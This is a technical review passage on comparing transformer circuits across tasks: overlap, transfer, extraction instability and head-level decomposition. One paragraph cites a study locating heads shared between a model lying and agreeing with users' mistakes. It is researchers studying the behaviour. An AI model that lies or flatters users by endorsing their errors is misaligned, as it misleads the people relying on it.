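Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict whether one circuit will do the other's task better than the reverse. Suppose one circuit has 40 components and another has 69, including all 40 of the first, so that their overlap is 40/69, or 0.58. The larger circuit may well be able to do the smaller one's task, but the smaller one lacks 29 components that the larger one uses. Hanna and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for their result, since the Hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others. It also scores moderately well on subject–verb agreement and on a test of gender bias, which have little to do with categories of objects.

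High transfer from a large circuit is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the whole model, treated as a circuit, would score 1 on every task. A fair comparison would use circuits of equal size, or check whether an equally large circuit for an unrelated task scores just as high.

But size can't be the only factor. Hanna and colleagues also calculated what share of each circuit's components another circuit contained, which allows for differences in size. This measure reflected the wide reach of the Hypernymy circuit, but it overestimated the similarity of other pairs, including Hypernymy and Greater-Than. Some connections matter much more than others. A circuit that lacks the often crucial connection from the input to the first MLP block may fail even if it has nearly everything else.

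The connections between the shared components can also differ. The circuits for Hypernymy and Capital-Country have a high overlap in components but not in connections. A component in both circuits may therefore receive useful information in one and corrupted information in the other.

A score of 0.61 may also mean that the Hypernymy circuit barely prefers the right country. Hanna and colleagues divide each cross-task score by the score of the task's own circuit, so if Capital-Country's own circuit scored between 0.85 and 1, the undivided score was between 0.52 and 0.61. The intact model, which scores 1, prefers the right country to the one from the corrupted prompt by 6.12 logits on average. The fully corrupted model, which scores 0, prefers the wrong one by 6.72. The Hypernymy circuit's average preference for the right country would therefore be between −0.1 and 1.1 logits.

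### String edits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested the same question on tasks with known relationships. They trained a small transformer to perform ten string operations, such as copying, repeating and reversing. Unlike the other models discussed here, it has separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. They found a circuit for each operation, made up of individual activations instead of whole heads and MLP blocks.

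In the table, accuracy is the share of strings that a circuit got completely right on the other operation. "Swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, "shift" moves the first symbol to the end, and "echo" adds a second copy of the last symbol.

| Pair of operations | Overlap | First circuit on second task | Second circuit on first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse and swap | 0.42 | 1% | 27% |
| Swap and shift | 0.38 | 7% | 0% |
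| Reverse and shift | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Copy and echo | 0.39 | 0% | 83% |
| Copy and repeat | 0.27 | 0% | 90% |

Copy and repeat have the lowest overlap of any pair in the table, but the best transfer in one direction, from repeat to copy. This makes sense because repeating a string includes copying it once. Reversing, swapping and shifting all move symbols around, and their circuits share more activations, but those circuits mostly can't do one another's tasks.

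Circuit size doesn't explain this pattern either. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the copy circuit, the smallest of the ten, is largely contained in the others. But by their measure, the repeat circuit contains only 42% of it and copies 90% of strings correctly, while the reverse circuit contains 57% and copies none, so it matters more which activations two circuits share than how many.

#### When the right answers coincide

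A circuit can also seem to transfer between two tasks because they have many of the same right answers. Mondorf and colleagues scored how closely a circuit's predictions matched the full model's at each position in the output. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task, which exchanges the first and last symbols of a string and leaves the rest unchanged. A circuit that only copies will therefore get most positions right. At the positions where copy and swap require different symbols, the copy circuit scored 0.01.

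A test that runs one task's circuit on another task should therefore include prompts for which the two tasks have different answers. For bracket closing and copying, one such prompt is `[ ] ( [ ] [ ] (`. Copying the token after the earlier `(` gives `[`, while closing the open bracket gives `)`.

The replacement values may make transfer look worse than it is. When Mondorf and colleagues ran the copy circuit on swap, they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average over copy prompts. Those averages may contain a signal to copy. The circuit could then fail to swap because of that signal, even if it contains part of the mechanism for swapping. Hanna and colleagues avoid this problem by taking replacement values from corrupted prompts for the task they are testing.

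#### Combining circuits

Mondorf and colleagues also combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one. Alone, the repeat circuit got 6% of echo strings right and the reverse circuit got none, but the combined circuit got 78%. Combining the swap and reverse circuits gave 33% accuracy on shift, compared with 7% for swap alone and 0% for reverse alone.

They see this as a sign that the network is partly modular. Some combinations may instead work because they keep more of the network. Adding the same number of activations from an unrelated circuit, or at random, would help distinguish the two explanations. Accuracy on reversing also fell from 96% with the reverse circuit to 10% with the repeat and reverse circuits combined. The combination keeps everything in the reverse circuit, so reversing must depend on more than those activations. The extra activations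 may interfere with it, or the replacement values from the repeat task may.

### Ten tasks in larger models

The most extensive comparison is *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025). It covers ten tasks in five open models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 8 billion parameters (a Llama, a Gemma, a Qwen, a Mistral and an OLMo). Five "formal" tasks test the form of language and include subject–verb agreement and making plurals of invented words. The other five, called "functional", test reasoning, factual knowledge or keeping track of a situation, and include IOI, Colored Objects and Greater-Than.

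They asked whether language models separate formal and functional abilities as the human brain seems to, with a single network for the formal ones. The models don't show this separation when judged by how much their circuits overlap. The median overlap in connections was 0.15 between two formal circuits, and 0.11 both between two functional circuits and between a formal and a functional circuit.

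These overlaps are low, but an overlap of 0.11 is still far above chance. Two random circuits that each contain 2% of a model's connections would have an overlap of about 0.01. Differences in circuit size also limit how high the overlap can be. The average circuit for subject–verb agreement contains 0.71% of a model's connections, and the one for Colored Objects contains 3.00%, so their overlap would be only 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. For circuits of very different sizes, an overlap of 0.11 may therefore be almost half the maximum.

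Cross-task faithfulness gave a different result. Both formal and functional circuits did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type. Differences in circuit size or task difficulty can't easily explain this pattern, because a large circuit should do well on both types of task, and an easy task should be easy for both types of circuit.

This fits Hanna and colleagues' cautious conclusion that formal tasks may share mechanisms despite their low overlap. But it could also reflect the kind of answer each task requires. Several formal tasks require a choice between two grammatical forms, such as "is" and "are" or "he" and "she", while most functional tasks require a particular name, object, colour or place. A circuit might transfer between two formal tasks because it helps the model choose between word forms, even if the model works out which form is right in a different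 way for each task.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) looks at tasks that require the same calculation in different formats. It reports that models almost always failed on sums in verbal formats when they didn't engage the circuit they used for sums in numerals. When they did engage it, they succeeded more often, but not always. Failing to engage the circuit may not directly cause the wrong answers, though, because misreading the words could lead to both.

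### Two other explanations for shared components

Some components, like the core that Li and Subramani found across six tasks, belong to many circuits because almost any task needs them. Comparing each prompt with a corrupted version keeps some of these components out of the circuits. But the first MLP block processes the word that differs between the two versions, so it will often appear in both tasks' circuits even if the tasks have nothing else in common.

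Two tasks can also share components because they have the same possible answers. For example, in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and measured how the balance between the letters affected its preference for "yes" or "no". Neither answer was correct. They then chose eight heads whose outputs accounted for much of that effect.

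Next they tested those heads on a task in ordinary language. The model read 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answered yes or no when asked whether one state had more support than the other. Zeroing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while zeroing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. Zeroing heads chosen on the language task itself lowered it by 15.2.

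The model may use the same heads to weigh evidence in both tasks, or the heads may only help it express a preference between "yes" and "no". Li and colleagues acknowledge that these results can't distinguish the two explanations. In another experiment that bears on the question, they kept the letter strings and changed only the two possible answers. The table compares heads chosen for the answers "various" and "successful" with heads chosen separately for each new pair of answers.

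| New pair of answers | Effect removed by the original heads | Effect removed by newly chosen heads | Overlap between the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" and "no" | 77% | 81% | 0.61 |
| "A" and "B" | 70% | 86% | 0.39 |
| "cat" and "dog" | 38% | 64% | 0.24 |

The evidence was the same each time, so the differences must come from the answers. The two columns of effects are hard to compare exactly because the sets of heads vary in size. But in a wider test with 256 pairs of answers and four ways of ordering the letters, one fixed set of heads met the researchers' standard for strong reuse in only 6% of cases. Many of the selected heads therefore seem to depend on which answers are available. If the language task had used answers other than "yes" and "no", the transfer might have been much weaker.

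### Tests that could distinguish the explanations

A researcher can separate the explanations by choosing control tasks that share at most one feature with the original. Suppose she suspects that a model closes brackets and quotation marks with the same routine. She finds the bracket circuit and runs it on three other tasks. One is closing quotation marks, which also requires matching an opener. Another is copying a repeated sequence of closing brackets such as `) ] } ) ]`, where the answer is a closing bracket but there is no opener to match. The third is subject–verb agreement, which has neither feature.

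| Main reason the bracket circuit transfers | Closing quotation marks | Copying closing brackets | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task needs its components | High | High | High |
| Its components produce closing brackets | Low | High | Low |
| Its components find the unmatched opener | High | Low | Low |

Real scores will be less tidy, because the circuit probably contains components of all three kinds. It also lacks any components that specifically produce quotation marks, so its score on quotation marks may be modest even if the matching routine is the same. That score should be judged by whether it is clearly higher than the other two. Several unrelated controls are better than one, since a single control might happen to share something with brackets. The model should also do the control tasks about equally well.

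The prompts for different tasks should have as little content in common as possible. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) counts a head as shared between lying and agreeing with a user's mistakes only if it ranks near the top for both behaviours on prompts with different content. The paper also compares the overlap with what chance would produce, including a comparison that accounts for the heads' layers. These precautions make a coincidence less likely, but the overlap could still come from a shared answer format.

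If the controls support a shared mechanism, the researcher can test it more directly by moving a signal from one task to the other. She records the shared components' output on a bracket prompt and inserts it at the matching point in a quotation-mark prompt. If this signal gives the position of the unmatched opener, later components should now attend to the position it indicates. In their wider tests on language, Li and colleagues inserted values from the language task itself, so their results show that some of the same heads matter to both tasks, but not that the heads send the same signal in both.

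## If two circuits differ, are their mechanisms different?

Two very different circuits can belong to the same mechanism, because there are often several adequate sets of connections that a discovery method could return. A single circuit can also combine two mechanisms if the prompts used to find it require both.

### How one mechanism yields several circuits

ACDC, a widely used greedy method, can find different circuits for two sets of prompts even when the model works in the same way on both. It goes through the model's connections one at a time, replaces each with its value on a corrupted prompt, and permanently deletes it if the output changes by less than a threshold, say 0.0010. Suppose that two heads, P and Q, can each give an induction head the identity of the previous token. On one set of prompts, replacing P's connection changes the output by 0.0009, so ACDC deletes it. Q is then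 the only source of the information, so its connection stays. On the other set, replacing P's connection changes the output by 0.0011, so it stays. Replacing Q's connection then changes the output by only 0.0009, so ACDC deletes it. ACDC therefore keeps Q in the first circuit and P in the second.

The number of possible circuits grows quickly with the number of such choices. If a mechanism has five steps, and each step needs only one of two connections, there are 32 minimal circuits. Two of these chosen at random have an average overlap of 0.36.

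### Copying rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues looked for this effect by changing the words in a copying task without changing the task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model must continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four bands, based on how often they occur in the models' training text. A control condition samples words in proportion to their frequency. The researchers used only lowercase, single-token words and matched word lengths across the bands.

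They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they drew three new sets of words and prompts, which produced 75 circuits. Removing any of these circuits left the model at most 0.44% accurate, so the circuits contain something the task needs.

The circuits seem to specialize when judged by their connections. In every model, circuits for the same band overlap more than circuits for different bands, and circuits are larger for rare words in the four larger models. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% of prompts right in the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands got 71.7% right in the rarer ones.

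To test whether the differences matter, the researchers started with the core of connections found in all five conditions. They then added the connections they had labelled specific to one band and measured accuracy on every band. The last two columns show the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands |
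|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Each band's connections helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own, while the same number of random connections added at most 3 points. The small advantage on their own band disappeared under zero knockout.

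The gains are oddly large, though. In every model, the gain on the same band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, yet in a separate breakdown, connections found for only one band account for almost none of that gap. Perhaps the unusual connections and the widely shared ones can replace each other, so adding either group first closes the gap. It seems more likely that the test added everything in a band's circuit outside the core, since the accuracies on other bands also match those of the full circuits. If so, the test would show that whole circuits transfer between bands, which still counts against specialization, but it wouldn't show that the unusual connections are interchangeable.

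A looser core, made up of connections found in at least three of the five conditions, gives clearer evidence. In the four larger models, it closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The strict core also contains the familiar copying heads. In Pythia-1.4B, it includes all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the answer as an induction head would. Connections found for only one band often involve heads that attend to the first token or spread their attention widely.

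Those connections are also unstable. Only about 1% of them appeared in all three draws for their band, compared with 57% to 82% of the connections in the strict core. Most of them also scored too low on an independent measure of importance to be included in a circuit of the same size, as we would expect if small differences in the prompts determine which ones survive.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then recorded the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into the model's run on another. In the four larger models, the output matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time at the most effective layer, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But that layer was always at least four-fifths of the way through the model. By then the last position probably contains the answer, which would carry over however the model had found it. The transfer tests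 are therefore better evidence of a common mechanism.

Word frequency does affect when the model reaches an answer. The model reaches it 78% to 90% of the way through its layers for rare words, and 61% to 72% for common ones. The researchers don't know why.

### Keeping a component or keeping a connection

How good a circuit looks depends heavily on which connections the researcher keeps when testing it. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the method selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one selected connection. If a circuit contains only the connection from head A to head B, and A also feeds 50 other components, source-level evaluation keeps all 51 connections.

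For the strict core in Pythia-1.4B, this inflates accuracy from about 12% to about 97%. In Pythia-70M, it inflates accuracy by 22 percentage points. A source-level test could therefore make a bracket circuit seem able to copy, because the test includes connections that the circuit doesn't contain. The test also can't distinguish two circuits that have different connections from the same components.

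### A case with two known mechanisms

Finding no functional difference between frequency bands means little if the tests can't detect one. To check whether they could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers, each with four layers of four heads, on a task where a cue at the start of the prompt determined which of two rules applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer from a memorized table.

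Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, knocking out the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not recall, and knocking out the MLP blocks in those layers impaired recall but not copying. The researchers used these six models to test the same procedure.

| Comparison | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, same condition | Accuracy, different condition |
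|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency bands, Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |
| Copying and recall, six small models | 0.789 | 0.211 | 99.9% | 57.7% |

Overlaps of 0.366 and 0.211 look very different when each is compared with the overlap between repeated extractions, though either alone would suggest separate circuits. Accuracy differs even more clearly. The test for the small models compares the answers that the two rules give, so 57.7% is not much better than guessing.

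The two rules resemble copying and word completion, because completing a new word also depends on something the model learned in training. But the researchers kept only models in which the two routes were already clearly separate. The control shows that their tests can detect a clean division, but a language model may have only a partial one.

### What the frequency study can't rule out

The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting a same-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and could easily have missed a smaller one. ACDC also kept or removed each connection at every position in the text at once, so two bands that use the same connection at different positions would look alike. A separate check did find slight differences of this kind. The researchers didn't test whether rare and common words use different features inside the same component.

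They repeated part of the study with a subject–verb agreement task, in which the models chose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. They again extracted 75 circuits, and the connections specific to one band helped other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own. The same-band advantage was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M, where it was 1.9 points. Circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger this time, so that pattern may be specific to copying. The replication didn't include the swaps of internal states or the source-level comparison.

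All this evidence concerns different words in the same task. It shows that a difference between circuits doesn't establish separate mechanisms, but it can't show that brackets and copying share a mechanism.

### Can two circuits for one task have almost nothing in common?

Repeated searches on the same data usually find fairly similar circuits. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports 12 searches for each of three tasks in GPT-2 Small, with a different random starting point each time. The circuits for a task were about equally faithful, and most pairs had an overlap of 0.5 to 0.7.

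Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for circuits that were as different as possible. After finding one circuit $R$ for IOI in GPT-2, they added a penalty to the next search:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all connections and $\sigma(l_e)$ measures how strongly the search currently favours keeping connection $e$. The penalty therefore pushes the search away from connections in the first circuit.

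The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections but share only 96, or 4.1% of the connections found in either one. Each circuit got every prompt right with all other connections set to zero. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 connections, roughly half as many, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. They also found a circuit of just three connections, and after removing any one of the three, they could still find another good circuit.

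One of Chen and colleagues' results casts doubt on their conclusion that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which respond when other heads fail. Removing the first circuit leaves over 92% of the second circuit's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%, about what guessing between the two names would give. So the second circuit doesn't keep working independently when the first is gone. It may depend on some of the 96 shared connections, or the rest of the model may interfere with it unless the researchers switch everything else off.

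Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret their own results more cautiously, as direct evidence that extraction is unstable and that different circuits can do the same job, but not as proof that the model has several independent pathways. Knocking out several circuits, separately and together, would test this more directly.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) reports that even very small networks can have several valid circuits for one behaviour, and that a single circuit can have several valid interpretations. The researchers trained networks on logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. The paper raises the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be unique, and might only have to predict the model's behaviour or help people change it. That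 is a reasonable standard for many purposes, but someone who wants to remove copying without harming the model's handling of brackets would still need to know about the other circuits that can do the copying.

A similar ambiguity affects small groups of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons for each of a set of two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. He tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons by replacing their values with those from a simpler question, which asked only for the main character. Replacing all 12 made the model favour the simpler question's answer in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each had the same effect. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was below 4 logits, but in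 only 4 of the other 13. Some of the apparent redundancy may therefore arise because those answers were easy to change. The study is small, and Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the results.

### One circuit, several mechanisms

A circuit can be faithful to a whole dataset because it contains a separate mechanism for each part of the dataset. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing prompts from two tasks, addition and entity binding. An entity binding prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. The researchers kept the top 5% of connections in Llama 3.1 8B and measured faithfulness on each task.

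| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well as each task's own circuit. Of its connections, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who treated the mixed dataset as one task could not have told from the faithfulness scores that it combined two.

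The same thing could happen within an ordinary task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested each variant's circuit on the others. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, the circuit for the first object in a list scored 0.93 on prompts about that object but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The circuits for copying variants transferred in both directions for all nine pairs.

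Overlap did not predict transfer well. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

The seven complete failures are the best evidence of different mechanisms, while one-way transfer could just mean that one circuit contains the other. But these failures need comparing with transfer between circuits extracted separately for the same variant, because Rai and colleagues allowed for variation among the test prompts but not between extractions. If circuits for the same variant sometimes fail to transfer to each other's prompts, some of the failures between variants may also be due to variation between extractions.

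They suggest grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. Their method computes a gradient score for every connection on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores, and finds a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about which prompts use different mechanisms.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for every prompt in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They start from the components that directly affect the answer and identify the earlier signals that made each attention head attend where it did. In GPT-2 Small, the IOI circuits fell into two groups according to which of the two names came first. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by the prompts' wording instead.

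These groups probably differ in mechanism, not just in which of several equivalent paths they use. In GPT-2, when the answer was the second name, several heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and a later head used that mark to find it. When the answer was the first name, that mark couldn't identify it, and the later head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. But another language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so Franco and colleagues treat the descriptions as suggestive. They also didn't run one group's circuits on the other group's prompts, which would have shown whether the difference affects performance.

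### How to compare brackets, word completion and copying

A difference between the circuits for two tasks is informative only if it is larger than the difference between circuits extracted repeatedly for the same task. To compare a bracket task with a copying task, a researcher should extract several circuits for each, using the same method but fresh prompts each time, and then check whether the average overlap is lower between the tasks than within each one.

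Three extractions per task are enough to show how unstable the method is, but too few for a convincing test of the overlaps. She could shuffle the task labels and count how often a random split separates the circuits as well as the real one. With three extractions per task, the six circuits can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.1. With four per task, there are 35 possible splits, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.03.

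The choice of unit also affects the comparison. When Li and Subramani compared two scoring methods on the same task, the resulting neuron circuits had an overlap of only 0.16, even less than circuits made of heads and MLP blocks. But neuron circuits for unrelated tasks shared almost nothing. A low overlap between bracket and copying neurons could therefore still be meaningful if repeated extractions of each circuit overlap much more.

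A reliable difference in overlap isn't enough to show that the mechanisms differ, since the frequency bands produced such a difference without any clear difference in function. The researcher also needs to run each bracket circuit, keeping only its selected connections, on copying prompts and on a new sample of bracket prompts. Suppose the bracket circuits retain 95% of the model's accuracy on the new bracket prompts. If they also retain 90% on copying, the two tasks probably share most of their mechanism, provided the prompts require different answers. If they retain only 10% on copying, and the copying circuits do as badly on brackets, separate mechanisms are much more likely.

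The prompts within each task should vary too. The model can copy random tokens and English words by different routes, so a difference between the two sets of copying circuits may be real. For word completion, she should extract separate circuits for words with two pieces and words with three or more. If neither circuit works on the other's prompts, she shouldn't compare a single "word completion circuit" with the bracket circuit.

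## Can one component do different work for different tasks?

An attention head can matter to two tasks and still read different tokens, write different information or act at different places in the text for each. An importance profile can't show this, because it gives each head only one number per task.

At each position, a head's query and key matrices determine how much attention it gives to each position so far, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, $x_j$ the residual stream at $j$, and $W_{OV}$ the product of the value and output matrices. The head's output at position $i$ is

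$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The head's matrices are fixed, but everything else can differ between tasks. The attention weights might be largest on an open bracket in one prompt and on the token after an earlier match in another. Even with identical attention weights, the head writes in a different direction if $x_j$ contains a bracket type on one task and a word on the other. Its output may also matter at the last token for one task and at an earlier token for the other.

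The number of jobs one head can do is uncertain. The limited rank $r$ of its query and key matrices may not restrict it to $r$ kinds of match. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) hypothesizes that a head can attend to more than $r$ different subspaces if each one corresponds to a combination of a few of the head's basic directions.

### A head with at least three jobs

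One head in a four-layer transformer without MLP blocks acts as an induction head in some contexts, attends to the last few tokens in others, and compares indentation in code. Researchers ran the model on 5,000 prompts of web text and code from its training data and collected about 5 million rows of attention, each showing how the head distributes its attention from one position. They assigned a row to a simple behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the attention.

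In the most common type of row, the head attends to a few recent tokens. The next most common were inactive rows, in which the head attends to the markers at the beginning and end of a text, and rows that fit no category. Some rows mixed recent-token attention with induction. After a new line followed by three or seven spaces, about 87% of rows fit no category. The researchers think the head attends to another line with deeper indentation in most of these rows.

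They then wrote code prompts for three of the behaviours. In each prompt, they forced the head to attend only to the beginning-of-text token from one chosen position and left its attention from all other positions unchanged.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before and after | Average probability of the right token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
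| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

Doing the same at other positions made little difference, so all three behaviours depend on the head at specific positions. The prompts were narrow, though, and the induction set, for example, used only three pairs of tokens. The experiment also shows that the head attends to different positions, but not that it processes the tokens there differently. It might select a token by three different rules and then copy it in the same way each time. The researchers didn't work out how the head switches between behaviours.

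Knocking out this head would heavily damage performance on both a copying task and an indentation task. This would show that both tasks depend on the head, but it would be weak evidence that the model solves them in the same way.

### One function spread over several heads

A single function can also be spread across several heads, so that no one head performs it. In one example, a one-layer toy model with two heads reads a sequence of whole numbers. Whenever the sequence ends in 0, exactly two of the earlier numbers lie between 1 and 4, and that pair determines the right answer.

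The two heads prioritize these numbers in opposite orders. The first attends to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The second attends to a 1 if there is one, otherwise to a 4, then a 3, then a 2. If the pair is 3 and 4, the first head attends to the 3 and raises the scores of the answers for (3,1), (3,3) and (3,4). It leaves out (3,2) because it would have attended to the 2 in that pair. The second head attends to the 4 and raises the scores of the answers for (4,2), (4,3) and (4,4). The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one whose score both heads raise.

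The model gets every answer right, but knocking out either head would leave three candidates. A model doesn't always need to divide the work between two heads like this, because a single head with at least four dimensions can also solve the problem. Researchers often call this kind of division attention-head superposition, though Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to keep that term for layers that perform more computations than they have heads.

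*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) describes transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors. The models represented each factor in its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to the others. Even so, some heads contributed to several factors, and some factors also depended on more than one head. How the factors were divided among heads depended on the sequences, the number of heads and the course of training.

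This is possible because a factor needs only the right total across heads. In the invented example below, factor P needs half its information from the previous token and half from the token before that, while factor Q needs 80% and 20%.

| Head | Attention to previous token | Attention to the one before | Strength of writing to P | Strength of writing to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
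| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

P receives $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ from each token, although neither head attends to them equally. Knocking out head 1 damages both factors, even though the factors are independent. The paper proposes a similar calculation, called effective subspace attention, which combines heads' attention with what they write to each part of the residual stream. Because the researchers built the factors to be independent, the result is good evidence that a shared head doesn't imply a shared computation. It can't show how common this is in language models.

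### Splitting by neuron and by position

Circuits made of single neurons are more specific to their tasks than circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B almost fully accounted for its choice between singular and plural verbs. They also rescaled one neuron's activation on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, this made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

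The second result is more useful here because the neuron had a similar effect on many examples of one task. But these neurons are in the MLP blocks, so they can't show whether an attention head has several functions. Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons from the capital-city circuits by hand. If neurons like these appear in many circuits, excluding them would make different tasks look more separate than they are.

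We can also divide a head's work by position. Most automated searches add up a connection's scores over all positions, then keep the connection at every position or at none. A connection that scores +5 at one position and −4 at another therefore gets a total of only 1. A connection that scores 5 at a single position ranks below one that scores 0.6 at each of ten positions, for a total of 6.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. When they stopped positive and negative scores from cancelling across positions, 17.1% of the connections ranked in the top 1% changed. Ranking connections by their largest score at any position, instead of by the total size of their scores, changed 17.5% of them. Using a different sample of prompts changed only about 4%.

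Their method scores each connection separately at each position. For an attention head, it estimates the effect of changing the query at one position, or the key or value at another. A circuit can then include what a head reads from an opening bracket without including everything else the head does. On the Greater-Than task, these circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer connections. Part of that reduction probably comes from how connections are counted, because an ordinary circuit that needs a connection at one position must include it at every position.

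Comparing prompts of different lengths requires a way to match their positions. Haklay and colleagues group tokens into spans with the same role, such as the subject of a sentence, but every prompt must have the same spans in the same order. This requirement is hard to meet for brackets. The next token should be `)` after both `( [ ]` and `[ ] (`, but the unmatched opener comes before the completed pair in the first prompt and after it in the second. Comparing brackets with copying is even harder because the prompts share few roles besides the last token and the token that determines the answer.

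As with overlap, differences in position between two tasks need to be compared with the differences within one task. For copying, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that changing how common the words were shifted only an extra one or two percentage points of the shared connections' importance to other positions.

### Splitting the weight matrices

Parameter decomposition can divide a head without deciding in advance where the divisions lie. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads. They write each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces:

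$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes in one direction, $u_c$. Adding the small remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact. A piece of an attention matrix can span several heads.

A second network then learns to predict how much the model needs each piece at each position in a text. Its prediction $g_c$ runs from 0 (the model doesn't need the piece) to 1 (it does). To test these predictions, the researchers multiply each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. A piece with $g_c = 1$ therefore stays unchanged, while a piece with $g_c = 0$ can stay, shrink or disappear.

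The model's output should hardly change for any permitted combination. The researchers try random combinations and search for the ones that change the output most. Training adjusts the pieces and the predictions to limit these changes while minimizing the number of pieces marked as needed. An extra penalty on frequently needed pieces favors splitting a piece that does unrelated jobs on different texts. The finished decomposition had about 10,000 pieces, of which the model needed 205 at a typical position.

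Inside a head, the query and key pieces work in pairs. The attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ in head $h$ is, in essence,

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,c'} q_c(i)\; r^h_{cc'}(i-j)\; k_{c'}(j)$$

where $q_c(i)$ and $k_{c'}(j)$ are the responses of a query piece and a key piece, and $r^h_{cc'}$ is the fixed strength of that pair at a given distance.

#### Punctuation and previous tokens in one head

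One head in the second layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. That attention comes mostly from a query piece and a key piece that the model needs at almost every position. The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, brackets, new lines and some common words such as "the". This second pair directs attention to boundaries further back in the text.

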